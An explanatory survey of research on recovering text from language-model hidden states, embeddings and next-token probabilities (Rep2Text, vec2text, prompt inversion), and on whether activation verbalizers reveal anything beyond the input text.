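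Short texts are easier to recover. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter that turns one last-token state into inputs for a second language model, which then writes out the text. They scored the output with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share, in any order, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens, the score was between 0.45 and 0.64, depending on the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. When they trained the adapter on states paired with the wrong texts, performance collapsed, so the words didn't come only from the second model's knowledge of English.

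Reconstructions preserve the topic better than the details. In one, a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list for the 80th, and the number of films changed from 18 to 14. Most of the hidden states used for reconstruction came from middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery was best from around layers 10 to 15 of 32, so it would probably have been worse from the last layer.

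The theorem is consistent with the decoders' failure, because mutual information can be at its maximum while usable information is low. Injectivity is also little evidence of what a model has learned or uses, since a transformer with random weights is already injective.

### Recovering text from embeddings

The best-known method for inverting text embeddings, vec2text, comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It uses two trained models and works by repeated correction:

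1. The first model turns the embedding into a guess at the text.
2. The system computes the embedding of that guess.
3. The second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
4. The last two steps repeat until the embedding stops getting closer to the target.

In its best setting, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a text of that length takes up at most 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288 bits. Averaging the token states doesn't necessarily destroy word order, because each state already reflects its token's position and neighbours. Position information survived global average pooling in ResNet for a similar reason.

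In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to GTR-base, one of the two models in the original work, and to two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts that the method recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

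| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are far below 92%, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. GTR-base did worst of the three. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections, kept only one candidate at each step, and used texts from different sources than the training data.

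Some of the successes may also come more from the decoder than from the embedding. Many health questions begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a model can guess. This knowledge of common phrasing is the text equivalent of an image prior. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure its effect by running the method without the embedding.

In one example of the effect of such a prior, Zhao and colleagues trained vec2text on last-token states from Wikipedia passages and then tested it on short medical summaries. Given the state from a summary about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, its first model produced text about a man who was born and died in New York City.

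### Recovering prompts from next-word probabilities

The final linear layer of ResNet-50 reduces 2,048 activations to 1,000 logits, but in a language model this layer usually has more outputs than inputs. Llama-2 7B has 4,096 activations in its last state and 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the logits can preserve all the information in the state. The softmax removes only a constant shared by all the logits. Much more information is lost when the model picks a single token, which carries at most 15 bits.

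In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct prompts from a language model's next-token probabilities. For Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly. Its token-level F1 score, which measures how well the recovered tokens match those in the original prompt, was 78 out of 100.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities from several steps of generation. The method first compresses the probabilities at each step without losing information, which is possible because a few activations determine many logits. For example, if two activations, a = 3 and b = 1, produce four logits, a, b, a + b and a − b, the logits are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the last two can be calculated from the first two.

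Their method exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods, in one case raising the rate from 17% to 60%. If the first step's probabilities already determine the prompt, as the theorem suggests they usually do, the later steps strictly add no information about it, but they evidently make the existing information much easier for a decoder to use.

### Do descriptions of activations only restate the input?

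To understand a language model, researchers sometimes use a second model, a verbalizer, to describe the first model's activations in words. They might give the verbalizer the activations for a sentence about the United States and ask which currency the country uses. If the activations contain the sentence, the verbalizer could recover it and answer from its own knowledge, so a correct answer may not show what the first model knows.

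Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activations of a single token into an untrained verbalizer. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, trains the verbalizer and gives it the activations of every token. The comparison was a model of the same type that saw only the original text and the question. These are the average accuracies on six kinds of factual question:

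| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Access to the activations brought no advantage on average. Li and colleagues then trained a model to rebuild the input text from Llama's layer 15 activations. An ordinary Llama given the rebuilt text and the question also averaged 64%. A good score on these questions therefore can't rule out that LIT works by rebuilding the text, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

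A better test needs facts that the text doesn't contain and the verbalizer hasn't been trained on. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained only the model under study on them. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, but only 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. With entirely made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero.

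They also tried the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the model under study. A faithful verbalizer should then have found nothing. LIT instead gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Part of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

These results are good evidence that verbalizers draw on their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they miss facts present in the activations. On a larger set of invented people, a linear probe trained on the first model's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may not have contained the attributes in a readable form. The tests also used only models of about 8 billion parameters.

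Zhao and colleagues describe a 2026 verbalizer that learns first to rebuild the source text from an activation and then to make fewer false statements about it. This may make its descriptions more accurate, but an accurate description can still come entirely from the text. Li and colleagues suggest asking questions that the verbalizer and the model it describes answer differently when they read the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the other model's answer once it receives that model's activations, the text alone can't explain the change.
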